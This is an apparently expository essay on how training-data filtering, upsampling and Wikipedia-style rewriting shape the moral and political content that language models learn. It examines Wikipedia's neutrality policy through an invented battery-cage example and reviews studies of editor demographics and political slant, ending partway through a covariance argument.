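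What counts as good text depends on the test. Wettig and colleagues trained 512 very small models on different mixtures of formats and used the results to predict the best mixture for each test. For MMLU, the predicted mixture has six times the usual share of academic writing, and edited formats rise from 21.9% to 33.5%. For HellaSwag, tutorials make up a fifth of the mixture and edited formats fall to 16.1%. Personal formats rise slightly in both mixtures, to about 38%, but fall to 29% in a mixture for the two tests together. News articles and product pages lose share in all three. Wettig and colleagues warn that such predictions are sensitive to noise.

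Myntti and colleagues trained models on single registers of text, using up to 100 billion tokens for each, and their results also show which kinds of text improve scores on such tests. The models trained on instructions and on descriptions of things or people did best. The model trained on advertisements and commercial sites did poorly, and was worse than random guessing on one set of science questions.

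Models trained on mixtures did better than those trained on almost any single register. Adding opinion text to Myntti and colleagues' combination of instructions and descriptions improved the results considerably, especially on questions that require everyday knowledge. Adding news and blogs made little difference, while forum discussion lowered the scores. Models trained on the two best mixtures, both of which contained opinion text, beat a model trained on FineWeb, a widely used general web corpus.

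Reviews and opinion blogs, which are mostly unedited, proved more useful than news, which is mostly edited, so these rankings do not match the division between edited and unedited text. Since Myntti and colleagues trained only one model for each register, small differences in rank may be due to chance. They also note that their result for news disagrees with Norwegian research from 2025. But both their experiment and the predicted mixtures give a developer who chooses text based on the tests little reason to keep news reports or company pages, and good reason to keep explanations.

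Of these tests, Social IQa, which asks about everyday social situations, probably comes closest to moral questions. The model that Wettig and colleagues trained on FineWeb-Edu's selection scored 47.9% on it, compared with 49.9% without filtering and 50.7% with the DCLM filter. The drop is consistent with the loss of text about social life, but a two-point difference between single training runs is weak evidence. Developers are unlikely to notice any effect of filtering on the values in a corpus from the scores they use to choose a filter.

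### Repeating a source

A developer can also give a source more weight by training on it more than once. If a source contains $T$ tokens and the model trains on it $r$ times during a stage of $N$ tokens, the source's share of that stage is

$$e = \frac{T \times r}{N}$$

A small source can therefore become prominent if $r$ is large or $N$ is small. $N$ is small in mid-training, the short late stage of training on selected text.

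OLMo 2, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a useful example because the institute published the full mixture for each training stage. Walsh and colleagues used 3.7 billion tokens of text from Wikipedia and its sister project Wikibooks. This text appears once in the pretraining mixture of 3.90 trillion tokens, making up about 0.1% of it.

The mid-training mixtures contain roughly 50, 100 and 300 billion tokens. One copy of the same Wikipedia text makes up 7.11% of the smallest mixture and 3.57% of the middle one. The largest contains four copies, which make up 4.86%. Wikipedia's share is thus 35 to 75 times as large in mid-training as in pretraining, mostly because mid-training is so much shorter.

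Wikipedia's share of all training text remains tiny. To make the 7-billion-parameter model, Walsh and colleagues ran mid-training on the 50-billion-token mixture three times, each time starting from the same pretrained model, and averaged the three results. Each of the three models had trained on Wikipedia twice in all, which comes to 7.4 billion of about 3.95 trillion tokens, or 0.19%. Counting all three runs together, the share is 0.37%. The two larger models trained on more mid-training text, including the mixture with four copies of Wikipedia, but a similar calculation gives only about half a per cent for each.

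It is hard to say which of these percentages matters more. Mid-training comes last, so no later pretraining text can displace what the model learns from it. But Walsh and colleagues steadily reduced the size of the model's adjustments to zero during this stage, so the final tokens change the model very little.

Their experiments with mathematics show that a small amount of text added late in training can have a large effect. They continued training a pretrained model on 576 million tokens, about a third of them mathematical, and its score on 200 school-level problems rose from 28.5% to 63.5%. When mathematics made up only about a tenth of a larger mixture, the score still rose to 61%. Using two copies of the mathematical text in the first mixture raised the score slightly further, and using four copies did no better than two. But the mathematical text closely matched the test, and the model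 had been weak at such problems. A moral stance is a less specific target, and a model may already have learned from plenty of relevant text.

Wikipedia's share also understates how much encyclopedic writing the model trains on. About 95% of OLMo 2's pretraining tokens are web pages that passed the DCLM filter, and knowledge articles made up 6.9% of the DCLM selection in the table above. If that proportion roughly holds for OLMo 2, knowledge articles from the web supply about seventy times as many pretraining tokens as the separate copy of Wikipedia. Repetition also increases the share of academic papers. The largest academic source rises from 1.5% of pretraining tokens to 19.4% of the 300-billion-token mid-training mixture, where its share is four times Wikipedia's.

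This calculation is possible for few other models. For their research on detecting training texts, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) needed a model with open data from every stage of training. Of the model families they considered in *OLMO-DETECT*, only OLMo 2 and its successor, Olmo 3, qualified.

In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) repeated pages as well as sources. They first chose how much of each topic to include by training many tiny models on different mixtures and testing them, which gave far more weight to science and software. Within each topic, they then ranked web pages by a quality classifier's score and repeated the highest-scoring ones up to seven times, a method they call quality-aware upsampling.

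In their example, the model trains on the top 5% of pages seven times and not at all on the bottom 40%. Suppose, for simplicity, that every page in between appears once. The top 5% then contributes 0.35 units of text and the middle 55% contributes 0.55, so the top 5% supplies 39% of the training text. With a filter that discarded the same 40% but repeated nothing, it would supply about 8%.

Repeating high-scoring pages magnifies any stylistic bias in the classifier. If encyclopedic style raises a page's score even slightly, the corpus may include that page several times rather than once. But if the classifier scores explanatory blog posts highest, those will be repeated most.

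### Rewriting pages as encyclopedia articles

An encyclopedic style can raise a page's score, so a developer may have a model rewrite ordinary web pages in that style and train on the result. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz name two projects that did this before their own experiment: Pratyush Maini and colleagues' 2024 paper *Rephrasing the Web* and Nvidia's Nemotron-CC corpus. Both used Wikipedia-style paraphrase to improve low-quality text after filtering. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz say that neither set explicit guidelines for how much the rewriting model could change.

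That freedom matters when a page contains a moral judgement. The forum post about hens might come out like this, in another invented example:

> Former workers in the egg industry have criticised conditions in battery-cage facilities. Some consumers avoid eggs from caged hens for this reason.

The facts are close to those in the original, but nobody in the new version says that cages are wrong. It reports an opinion where the original made a direct assertion. It turns one person's summer in a shed into the view of "former workers", and it omits the complaint that people who say "they're just chickens" never had to hear the birds. A more careful prompt might have kept all of this, but a prompt that asks only for the style of Wikipedia doesn't specifically call for it.

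The rewritten passage is also not edited text in the sense used here, because no one has checked it against a standard or asked for a source, as an encyclopedia's contributors would. It still has the neutral tone of an encyclopedia entry, and a classifier such as WebOrganizer could easily label it a knowledge article. As rewritten pages enter training corpora, counts of encyclopedic formats will become less reliable estimates of how much text people have edited.

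In Olmo 3's mid-training mixture of 100 billion tokens, Wikipedia appears only in rewritten form, as "Wiki To RCQA", a synthetic set of questions and answers that makes up 3.0% of the mixture. A second set, "Reddit To Flashcards", makes up 5.9%. By Ettinger and colleagues' source labels, about 57% of the mixture is synthetic, and most of that is mathematics, code and worked reasoning.

The Reddit set, which originated as personal text, is nearly twice the size of the Wikipedia set. But the posts were rewritten as flashcards, and a short question and answer can preserve little of the original writer's voice. How much moral judgement remains depends on the rewriting model's instructions and on which posts it received. Determining what Olmo 3 learned about morals from Reddit at this stage would require reading the flashcards.

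## What does Wikipedia's neutrality policy do to a moral claim?

A model that rewrites web pages in the style of Wikipedia copies how encyclopedia articles sound. Wikipedia's volunteer editors write that way because they follow its neutral point of view (NPOV) policy. Larry Sanger, who founded Wikipedia with Jimmy Wales, drafted the policy's forerunner in 2000 for an earlier encyclopedia project. In *Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia*, Johnson, Liou and colleagues (2025) count 126 language editions that now have a similarly titled policy. Editions interpret it differently, and the rules below come from the English edition.

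### The rules

The policy's aim is an article that describes a dispute without joining it. Five rules determine most of what happens to a moral claim:

1. Editors must not state opinions as facts. They attribute an opinion to whoever holds it.
2. Editors must not state seriously contested assertions as facts. If reliable sources conflict, the assertion counts as an opinion and needs attribution too.
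3. Editors must not state facts as opinions. If reliable sources don't contest a statement, the article makes it directly.
4. The language should be nonjudgmental, with neither sympathy nor disparagement.
5. Each view gets space in proportion to its prominence in reliable sources. Editors call this "due weight".

The policy illustrates the first rule with a moral judgement. An article should not state that genocide is evil, but it may report that a named person has described genocide as "the epitome of human evil". The rule evidently applies even to moral judgements that few readers would dispute, whereas editors may state an undisputed fact, such as that the sky is blue, without attributing it to anyone.

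In *Neutral point of view/Archive 49*, from Wikipedia's neutral point of view talk page, one editor objects to the example and reports that at least two people in a discussion didn't recognise it as policy. The editor argues that a professional encyclopedia should call genocide a crime against humanity instead. That wording would still condemn genocide, but on the authority of international law, and an article could probably use a settled legal classification without attributing it to anyone.

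The third rule exists because attribution can mislead. "Scientists believe that the Earth is round", an example from Johnson and colleagues, makes a fact look like an opinion. The policy gives a more serious example, in which an article says that according to Simon Wiesenthal the Holocaust was a programme of extermination, but that David Irving disputes this. Both attributions would be accurate, but readers would see one man against another and might not learn that hardly anyone agrees with Irving.

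### One sentence, edited step by step

Suppose a new contributor adds this invented sentence to an article about battery cages:

> Greedy egg companies still cram hens into barbaric battery cages where they can't even spread their wings, which is plainly wrong, but the companies claim it keeps eggs cheap.

An editor might start with "plainly wrong", which is an opinion. Changing it to "many people think this is wrong" would not be enough, because the policy treats unnamed crowds as "weasel words" (a published survey could support "most people think"). The editor needs a named holder, and finds a newspaper report that quotes an animal charity, here the fictional Poultry Welfare League:

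> Greedy egg companies still cram hens into barbaric battery cages where they can't even spread their wings. The Poultry Welfare League, an animal charity, considers this wrong. The companies claim it keeps eggs cheap.

Next, an editor would remove or replace the loaded words. "Greedy", "cram" and "barbaric" are easy to spot, but "still" also implies that the practice is out of date, and "even" adds indignation. "Claim" becomes "say" because the policy lists "claim" as a word that can cast doubt on a speaker. "Battery cage" can stay, although producers may prefer "colony housing", because the policy allows a name that most sources use, even if it seems to pass judgement, as "Boston Massacre" does.

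> Egg companies keep hens in battery cages, where the birds cannot spread their wings. The Poultry Welfare League, an animal charity, considers this wrong. The companies say the cages keep eggs cheap.

The editor then checks which statements reliable sources contest. Suppose that they agree about the wings and also about the price. Both are then facts, and "the companies say" has to go:

> Egg companies keep hens in battery cages, where the birds cannot spread their wings. The Poultry Welfare League, an animal charity, considers this wrong. The cages lower the cost of eggs.

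The companies' reason is now stated as a fact, while the charity's verdict is still presented as an opinion. The charity's reason, that the birds can't spread their wings, is also a fact. Editors can therefore include the reasons for and against the cages in the article, but they can't say which matter more.

Finally, the editor considers due weight. Suppose that the published literature has a great deal about cost and disease, several newspapers have covered national bans, and the charity's view appears in two news reports. The passage might end up like this:

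> Battery cages lower the cost of eggs and limit the spread of some diseases. Hens in them cannot nest or spread their wings. Several countries have banned the cages, and animal charities such as the Poultry Welfare League consider them wrong.

The contributor's sentence was mostly an accusation. In the final version, only the last of the four sentences reports a moral judgement. The editor could have put that sentence first without breaking any rule about wording.

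| Value content | After the edit |
|---|---|
| Moral assertion in the writer's voice | Gone |
| Loaded words | Gone, except in established names |
| Reported judgement | Stays if a reliable source has published it |
| Presupposed norm | Stays unless the sources make an issue of it |
| Selection, order and proportion | Stay, with published sources as the guide |

Presupposed norms remain in Wikipedia articles partly because the policy allows them. Its passage on necessary assumptions lets editors leave a dispute to another page, since almost no article could be written without assuming something that somebody disputes. An article on battery cages can therefore assume that it is acceptable to keep hens for their eggs, and leave the objection to an article on animal rights. If a model is trained on Wikipedia, its training data will contain the assumption in articles on poultry, omelettes and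 farm economics, and the objection in far fewer places.

The policy recognises that an editor can slant an article by choosing and arranging facts, but this is much harder to police than a loaded adjective. Anyone can search for "barbaric", but someone who objects to the order of four accurate sentences has to argue for a different order.

The policy also tends to remove strong feeling. It discourages directly quoting people in a heated dispute and recommends summarising their views in a formal tone. A protester's "cruelty with planning permission" would probably become "opponents consider the cages cruel", which states the same judgement without the anger.

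### Which words editors remove

Wikipedia keeps every past version of an article, and editors usually leave a short comment explaining each change. Linguists have used these records to study what editors consider biased. The two best-known studies are by Marta Recasens and colleagues (2013) and Reid Pryzant and colleagues (2020). *Seeing Like an AI* (Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes both and reuses the second study's data.

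Pryzant and colleagues started from 423,823 revisions made between 2004 and 2019. They kept those whose editors had given neutrality as a reason, and dropped revisions that changed only grammar or were unusually short or long. They then matched each original sentence with its replacement by measuring the word sequences the two shared. Each pair in the resulting Wikipedia Neutrality Corpus consists of a sentence that an editor judged biased and that editor's correction.

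The corpus covers three kinds of biased wording. Framing bias comes from loaded or one-sided words, such as "barbaric". Demographic bias comes from assumptions about groups of people, such as that a farmer must be a man. Epistemological bias comes from words that affect how far a reader believes a statement, and it can hide a moral assertion in what looks like a report of somebody's opinion. In "The charity pointed out that the cages are cruel", the the words "pointed out" imply that the cages really are cruel, whereas "said" would only attribute that view to the charity.

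Ordinary readers often can't tell which word an editor objected to. Recasens and colleagues tested people on edits in which a single word made the sentence biased. People picked the right word 37% of the time, and the researchers' software did so 34% of the time. Pryzant and colleagues later trained a model to rewrite such sentences, and it matched the editor's wording 46% of the time.

These studies cover only part of the policy. Ashkinaze and colleagues chose the corpus because its edits concern wording and need no outside information, so it is little help in studying edits that add a missing viewpoint or shorten an overlong one. Johnson and colleagues consider due weight as important as tone, and often much harder to assess.

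### Whose judgement counts

Due weight depends on how common a view is in reliable sources, and explicitly not on how common it is among Wikipedia's editors or the general public. If most people in a country thought battery cages were wrong but the published literature was mostly about egg prices, the article would be too. An editor could add a published opinion poll, but only as one more fact about the subject.

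The policy still includes a test that Wales suggested in 2003. If most people in a field hold a view, an editor should easily find it in standard reference works. If a significant minority holds it, the editor should easily be able to name prominent supporters. A view that only a tiny minority holds doesn't belong in the encyclopedia, even if it is true, except perhaps on a page of its own.

The policy recommends books, journal articles, and publishers with a reputation for checking facts as sources. Wilmot (2026), in *A Wikipedia Of Alternative Facts?*, recounts how Wales explained on CNN that a peer-reviewed medical paper carries more weight than a tabloid's claim. This makes good sense for a question such as whether caged hens have weaker bones, because researchers can measure bones.

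Nobody can measure in the same way whether the cages are wrong, yet the same sources determine which moral views an article includes and how much space they get. These sources include philosophers' journal articles, court rulings, and newspaper columns and reports that quote charities. A former shed worker who posts on a forum doesn't count as a source until a journalist interviews her. An article's moral baseline is therefore the range of opinion among people whom universities, courts and large newspapers publish or quote.

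This range is wider than it may sound. Johnson and colleagues explain that a source can be biased and still reliable. A government's website is a reliable source for that government's position, and by the same reasoning an egg producers' association is a reliable source for what egg producers think. The English edition also has no fixed list of permitted sources, though it keeps a table of "perennial sources" that summarises past decisions about outlets editors often argue over.

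Wales's test is awkward for morality because some moral views that are now standard began with a handful of people. An encyclopedia that applied the test would have left those people out until others started writing about them. Editors may report a change in published moral opinion but may not anticipate it.

### Disputes over what neutrality requires

The case for the policy is that people with opposed moral views can use it together. An editor who thinks battery cages are fine and one who thinks they are an outrage can agree on what a veterinary committee concluded without either converting the other, and readers can look up the source. Johnson and colleagues, most of whom work for the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that hosts Wikipedia, argue that reliable sources are a better baseline than an ideal of objectivity that nobody can attain. In March 2025 the Foundation announced a working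 group on common standards for neutrality and argued that Wikipedia needed the principle more than ever. The announcement was reproduced in The Signpost (2025), a newspaper by and for Wikipedia's volunteers.

The most prominent recent dispute is about genocide, the subject of the policy's own example. In 2024 editors changed the title of an article about allegations of genocide in Gaza to "Gaza genocide". According to Ynet's *Amid Gaza war, Wikipedia editors conclude Israel guilty of genocide*, supporters of the new title cited a broad academic consensus. The article's first sentence describes, without attribution, Israel's "intentional, and systematic destruction of the Palestinian people" in Gaza.

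In November 2025 Wales objected on the article's discussion page that the claim of genocide is "highly contested" (Semafor, *Wikipedia founder says ‘Gaza genocide’ page lacked neutrality*, 2025). He suggested an opening saying that governments, NGOs and legal bodies have described Israel's actions as genocide or rejected the description. Wales has no special authority over articles, and Wilmot quotes one editor's reply: "Show your homework and argue your position."

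Another editor asked why the article should give partisan governments the same weight as the United Nations and human rights scholars. Wales answered, "Because that's what neutrality demands." The exchange appears in an unfinished draft for The Signpost, and Wales commented there that it might misrepresent his views. CAIR (2025), an American Muslim civil rights organisation, sided with the editors and accused Wales and Sanger of ignoring a broad consensus among genocide scholars, human rights organisations and UN experts.

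Almost every reader already takes the word "genocide" as a moral judgement, so neither side needed the article to call it evil. Both sides could accept that an article mustn't present a contested assertion as fact, or a fact as an opinion, but they disagreed about who can make an assertion contested. If only scholars and international bodies can, and they largely agree, then attributing the claim would create a false balance, whereas stating it outright takes a side if governments can too. Under the policy, this depends on "reliable sources", so editors still have to argue about which sources are reliable for this purpose.

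In *On genuine neutrality versus enforced consensus*, Sanger argues that editors now settle such arguments in the wrong way. He separates the question of whether Israel committed genocide from the question of how an article should describe people's views on it. He thinks editors should seek consensus only on questions of the second kind, but that in practice they pick an answer to the first and state it in Wikipedia's voice. His other example is the article on the theory that COVID-19 escaped from a laboratory, where editors state that there is no evidence of a laboratory's involvement. He says the FBI, the US Department of Energy and others dispute this.

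In *What happened to Wikipedia's neutrality?* (Washington Examiner, 2026), Sanger blames a series of rule changes. By his account, editors began to discourage "undue weight" in 2005, allowed articles to label theories as "fringe" by 2009, and introduced the table of perennial sources in 2018, while restricting most conservative outlets. He concludes that Wikipedia became "the voice of the establishment". The 2005 date is doubtful, since the policy's own history traces due weight to a 2003 message from Wales. Some version of the rule is therefore nearly as old as Wikipedia.

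Sanger's distinction is useful, but every encyclopedia still has to settle some questions about the world itself. An editor who writes that the Earth is round, without adding "scientists believe", has settled one. Sanger would require attribution wherever there is a serious public dispute, while the editors he criticises require it only where there is a serious dispute in the sources they accept.

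In *Wikipedia is built on a “neutral point of view”* (UTS, 2025), Heather Ford, a communications professor in Sydney who once served on the Foundation's advisory board, objects that the Foundation's draft guidelines for researchers treat Wikipedia's definition of neutrality as the only valid one. She points out that people often disagree about which sources are reliable and what counts as a consensus among them. This weakens the defence that the standard is checkable, because two people can check a claim against the sources only after they have agreed on the sources. Ford still wants editors to pursue neutrality, and she thinks most of Wikipedia's critics simply dislike its content.

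Wikipedia's neutrality policy removes words such as "cruel" and "evil" from an article's own voice, no matter how many people would agree with them. But it also lets an article use a word such as "genocide" in its own voice, with all its moral force, once editors decide that the institutions they trust agree that it applies.

### Can language models apply the policy?

Ashkinaze and colleagues asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Mistral-Medium to classify sentences from the Wikipedia Neutrality Corpus as biased or neutral. Half the sentences were biased originals and half were editors' corrections. Some prompts only asked for a judgement, some included the policy's guidelines word for word, and some added descriptions of the three kinds of biased wording. The researchers tried each prompt with and without ten labelled examples on the same topic, using 300 sentences for every combination of model and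 prompt.

The models were right 58% of the time across all combinations of model and prompt, compared with 50% for guessing. The best combination, GPT-4 with the policy and no examples, reached 63% (the abstract gives 64%). The choice of prompt made no statistically significant difference for any model, so models given the policy did about as well as those without it. Asking the models to reason before they answered didn't help either.

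The models also made different mistakes. Without examples, GPT-3.5 labelled 83% of the sentences biased, while Mistral-Medium tended to call sentences neutral and GPT-4 made both errors about equally. Their explanations suggest that they relied on simple cues such as highly subjective adjectives, which would help them detect the bias in "barbaric" but not in "pointed out".

The low scores call for some caution. All three models are old by now (the GPT-4 version dates from January 2024), and current ones may do considerably better. The answer key also records only what individual editors did. A sentence counts as neutral because one editor left it that way, and another might have changed it again the next day.

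The researchers then asked GPT-4 to correct biased sentences with as few changes as possible. It did better at this, removing 79% of the words that editors had removed, but it also changed much that they had left alone. Editors mostly removed words, whereas GPT-4 added more than it removed.

Crowdworkers compared the editor's version with GPT-4's without knowing which was which, and 70% rated GPT-4's as more neutral and 61% as more fluent. Ashkinaze and colleagues read a sample and judged that GPT-4 had sometimes applied the policy more thoroughly than the editor. Often, though, it had only improved the grammar and style, which may have influenced the crowdworkers, since a smoother sentence may sound more neutral to people who don't edit Wikipedia.

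A model can learn to sound neutral from patterns within sentences, such as mild adjectives and phrases like "critics argue". But an editor applying the policy also has to know whether reliable sources support a claim, which the sentence alone doesn't show. "Caged hens have weak bones" should stand as written if reliable sources agree, be attributed if they conflict, and be removed if they reject it. The corpus test covered the easier part of the policy, since it left out due weight, which requires an editor to survey a whole literature.

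Finished articles show little of how editors agreed on the wording. Ashkinaze and colleagues cite an estimate that 40% of Wikipedia edits go towards coordination between editors, such as reaching agreement. They also cite a study of the entry on clean coal technology, in which editors rewrote 39 facts a total of 142 times in three years. A model trained on the final wording learns from what the editors settled on, but usually not from what they rejected or why.

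## Who writes Wikipedia, and do models inherit their slant?

Wikipedia's neutrality policy leaves a lot to editors' judgement, including which sources are reliable and when a claim counts as contested. Most editors are volunteers (Pew Research Center, 2026). Almost anyone can become an editor, but some groups edit far more than others. If these groups differ in their moral or political views, the articles may lean towards the views of the most active groups, and a language model trained on the articles may learn to lean the same way.

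### The editors

The Wikimedia Foundation's *Community Insights* page says that the foundation surveys active editors every two years and collected its latest published data in March and April 2024. Wiki Education's *Wikipedia is missing people and perspectives* (2025) reports that 80% of editors worldwide identified as male, 14% as women and 5% as gender diverse, while 4% preferred not to say. (People could choose more than one category.) Among editors in the United States, 3% were Black or African American, compared with 14.2% of the population, and 3.2% were Hispanic or Latino, compared with 19.5%. Invitations to the next survey went out on 16 April 2026, according to the *Community Insights 2026* project page, but no results seem to have appeared yet.

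The available figures on age, education and country are older. *Can we cite Wikipedia?* (2025) describes the contributors in a 2018 survey as mostly white university graduates aged 30 or over. The survey had more than 3,700 participants, but its gender figures for the English edition come from only 88 of them. In 2011, 20% of editors across all languages lived in the United States, 12% in Germany and 7% in Russia, according to Wikipedia's page *Wikipedians/Demographics*. India, with 3%, was the only country outside Europe and North America in the top ten.

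Surveys like these can also misjudge the mix of editors, because some people are less likely to respond. In 2013, Benjamin Mako Hill and Aaron Shaw estimated the size of this error in a 2008 opt-in survey of readers and editors. Women made up 39.9% of its American readers but 49.0% in a representative Pew survey, so women were evidently less likely to take part. Hill and Shaw assumed that female editors were underrepresented to the same degree as female readers, which raised the estimated share of women among American editors from 17.8% to 22.7%. The Foundation now samples active editors and weights the answers, which should reduce some errors but can't remove the effect of people declining to answer. In 2024, The Signpost reported a somewhat more balanced gender ratio from a separate survey of readers and contributors, though the figures were unweighted.

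A small share of these editors does most of the editing. According to Wikipedia's statistics for the English edition, 775,435 registered editors made at least one edit in 2024, and about half of them were newcomers, many of whom never edited again. Roughly 309,000 registered users edit in a given month, and just over 5,000 of them, less than 2%, make a hundred edits or more, which adds up to at least half a million edits. A survey that counts every editor equally may therefore misrepresent who wrote most of the text. In a 2009 Foundation survey, for example, women made up only 6% of editors with more than 500 edits.

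None of these figures measures anyone's moral views. The closest is a 2020 study by Mandiberg, which *Can we cite Wikipedia?* summarises. It compared American counties and found less editing where religious practice was stronger. But those counties may also have fewer graduates or slower internet connections, and county data can't show what individual editors believe.

### From editors to articles

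Volunteers mostly write about what interests them, so who they are affects which subjects get an article. Biographies are the best-known example. Roughly 20% of biographies in the English edition are about women, up from less than 16% a decade earlier, when editors began a campaign to add more. The raw share is hard to interpret because historians and journalists have also written more about men, so it is better to compare people of similar prominence. *The Most Important Laboratory for Social Scientific and Computing Research in History* (2026), a review of research on Wikipedia, reports that women and people of colour are less likely to have an article than similarly notable white men.

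Deletion may contribute to the gender gap in Wikipedia's biographies. A 2021 study by Francesca Tripodi found that in April 2017 women were the subjects of 17% of published biographies but 41% of those editors nominated for deletion. The 41% figure covers only one month, and not every nomination leads to deletion.

The neutrality policy does little about gaps like these, because it mostly governs the content of existing articles. Editors could write ten articles on chicken breeds for every article on a campaign against cages without breaking any rule.

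Editors also decide which publications count as reliable. Johnson and colleagues cite research showing that once editors judge a source unreliable, the median time its citations stay in an article falls to about a third of what it was. Only a minority of regular contributors take part in community discussions, so a small group can change what thousands of other editors can cite.

Disputes over wording tend to favour editors who know the rules and have time to keep arguing. Research from 2011 found that editors were more likely to undo edits by new female editors. *Is Wikipedia Politically Biased?* (Rozado, 2024) cites another study, of arbitration, Wikipedia's last resort for disputes between editors, which found that judgements about sources and the enforcement of rules favoured left-of-centre views.

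Evidence is mixed on whether a different set of editors would produce a different encyclopedia. Wiki Education, a nonprofit, recruits university classes to edit Wikipedia, and most of its participants are women. One study found that the students' work in 2010–14 shifted content from popular culture and science towards the social sciences and humanities. However, Wiki Education approaches teachers in particular subjects, so the shift may be due more to the courses than to the students' gender. Katherine Maher, who later led the Wikimedia Foundation, argued in 2015 that much of Wikipedia's gender bias comes from the published sources it depends on. If she is right, new editors who followed the same sourcing rules would reproduce much of that bias.

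### Sentiment towards public figures

Rozado tried to measure political slant in the articles themselves, in a study he published with the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank. He collected 1,628 terms with political associations, mostly the names of politicians, judges, journalists and news organisations, and took most of them from existing lists to avoid choosing examples that suited a conclusion. He then searched a copy of the English Wikipedia from October 2022 and found about 3.8 million paragraphs containing these terms or a small set of test words.

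For each term, Rozado randomly sampled up to 200 paragraphs that used it and had GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model, label each use as positive, neutral or negative. He scored these labels as 1, 0 and −1 and averaged them. This produced about 175,000 labels, and a second random sample gave similar results. As a check, he confirmed that words such as "prosperity" scored well and Joseph Goebbels scored badly.

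Among recent US presidents, Supreme Court justices, senators, members of the House of Representatives and state governors, right-leaning figures had more negative average sentiment than left-leaning ones. The same was true of prime ministers of Western countries, American journalists and American news organisations. Rozado calls the tendency "mild to moderate". Text around right-leaning names was also labelled more often with anger and disgust, and text around left-leaning names more often with joy.

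Rozado found no such difference for British MPs or American think tanks. A general dislike of the right among editors would presumably affect these groups too. He suggests that British politics is less polarised, that some MPs share their names with people outside politics, and that think tanks provoke less emotion than journalists do. These guesses are reasonable, but he doesn't test them.

GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model used as the judge, may associate some politicians with bad things and so label a neutral paragraph negative because it contains their names. Rozado told the model to judge how the paragraph used the term, but he could also have replaced the names with a placeholder and checked whether the gap remained. In a separate analysis, he found a similar pattern by counting which words occur near each other, a method that needs no model as a judge, so bias in the judge is unlikely to explain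 the whole pattern.

A larger problem is what to compare the scores with. An accurate article about a politician who resigned over a bribe will contain negative sentences, and a neutral summary of hostile sources will be hostile in content. Johnson and colleagues argue that any claim of bias needs a comparison with something outside Wikipedia, which for the neutrality policy means reliable sources. Rozado gives reasons to doubt one rival explanation, that conservatives express more negative emotion and articles merely report it. But he doesn't compare Wikipedia's treatment of the same people with that of newspapers or another encyclopedia. His results show that the articles differ in tone between left and right, but not how much of the difference editors added.

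Sentiment towards politicians also differs from moral opinion. A model could learn warmer associations with one party's senators without learning a consistent position on caged hens. The two may be correlated if people with similar politics also share views on animals, but Rozado's method can't show this.

### Slant over time

Shane Greenstein and Feng Zhu used a different measure in a 2012 study of more than 20,000 articles on American politics. They looked for phrases that members of one party in Congress preferred. In Rozado's examples, Democrats favoured "estate tax" and "Iraq war", while Republicans favoured "death tax" and "war on terror". An article that used more of the Democrats' phrases counted as leaning Democratic. They found that the articles leaned Democratic on average, and they reported similar results in 2018.

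This measure is based on vocabulary, so it can detect slant in articles that mention no politician. But it can also count a plain name as a sign of sympathy with a party when an editor used it only because the policy prefers plain names. An editor who dislikes the estate tax might still write "estate tax" because "death tax" is a campaign slogan.

Johnson and colleagues report that Greenstein and Zhu found the English edition's slant falling steadily over its first ten years, particularly as editors created more articles and filled gaps. The average slant can fall this way without any old article becoming more neutral. If one article leans 10 points towards the Democrats and editors add another that leans 10 points towards the Republicans, the average for the two is zero. A model trains on both articles, but someone who reads only one still gets a slanted account.

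*The Wisdom of Polarized Crowds* (2019), by Feng Shi, Misha Teplitskiy and colleagues, estimated editors' politics from the articles they worked on and found that politically mixed groups produced better articles than one-sided ones, according to Wikipedia's own quality ratings. The study didn't measure slant directly, though a well-sourced and well-organised article is probably less slanted than a poor one. The finding does suggest that disagreement among editors helps, which fits the idea behind Wikipedia's neutrality policy.

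These findings are consistent with Rozado's. Greenstein and Zhu tracked party vocabulary over Wikipedia's first decade, while Rozado measured the tone around names in a single copy from 2022. Slant could have fallen over that decade without disappearing, or it could have risen again afterwards, as Sanger believes. To find out which happened, someone would have to apply the same measure to copies of Wikipedia from every year.

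### Similar associations in an OpenAI model

Rozado also asked whether OpenAI's models contain the same associations. He used word embeddings, which represent each word as a vector, a long list of numbers. Words that occur in similar contexts get similar vectors. He trained one set on Wikipedia alone and obtained another from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large.

The usual measure of how closely two vectors $\mathbf{a}$ and $\mathbf{b}$ match is their cosine similarity:

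$$\cos(\mathbf{a},\mathbf{b})=\frac{\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{b}}{\lVert\mathbf{a}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{b}\rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Rozado compared the political terms with 878 positive and 878 negative words from a standard list. In the Wikipedia embeddings, left-leaning terms were typically closer to the positive words and right-leaning terms closer to the negative ones. He found a mild to moderate correlation between the strength of these associations and their strength in OpenAI's embeddings.

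Rozado calls this evidence "suggestive" and concludes that Wikipedia most likely influenced the models. He notes that the models could hardly have influenced Wikipedia, since the articles in his 2022 copy mostly predate chatbots. OpenAI had also said it trained earlier models on Wikipedia. But he acknowledges that he can't rule out a hidden cause that affected both Wikipedia and the models.

The comparison is also indirect, because OpenAI offers text-embedding-3-large as a tool for searching and comparing text, separately from the models that answer questions in ChatGPT. An association in its vectors may not appear in a chatbot's answers. Rozado notes that base models show no strong ideological preferences on tests of political orientation, whereas models do after post-training, though he adds that such tests may not work well on base models. Even so, this is some evidence against the idea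 that political slant passes directly from an encyclopedia into an assistant.

### The common-source objection

The press is the most obvious common cause. Wikipedia's editors rely heavily on newspapers, and developers train models on news as well as on Wikipedia. If newspapers write unfavourably about a senator, Wikipedia and the model could both come to associate the senator with negative language without either affecting the other.

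A little algebra shows why a correlation can't settle the matter. For each public figure, let $p$ be how favourably the press writes about them. Let Wikipedia's treatment be $w = p + u$, where $u$ is whatever editors add or remove. Let the model's association be

$$m = a\,p + b\,w + e$$

where $a$ is the effect of reading the press directly, $b$ is the effect of reading Wikipedia, and $e$ is everything else. If $p$, $u$ and $e$ are unrelated, the covariance between Wikipedia and the model, which measures how far the two vary together, is

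$$\operatorname{Cov}(w,m) = (a+b)\operatorname{Var}(p) + b\operatorname{Var}(u)$$

If Wikipedia has no effect on the model, then $b = 0$ and the covariance is $a\operatorname{Var}(p)$. This is positive as long as the model learns something from the press, so Rozado's correlation would still appear.

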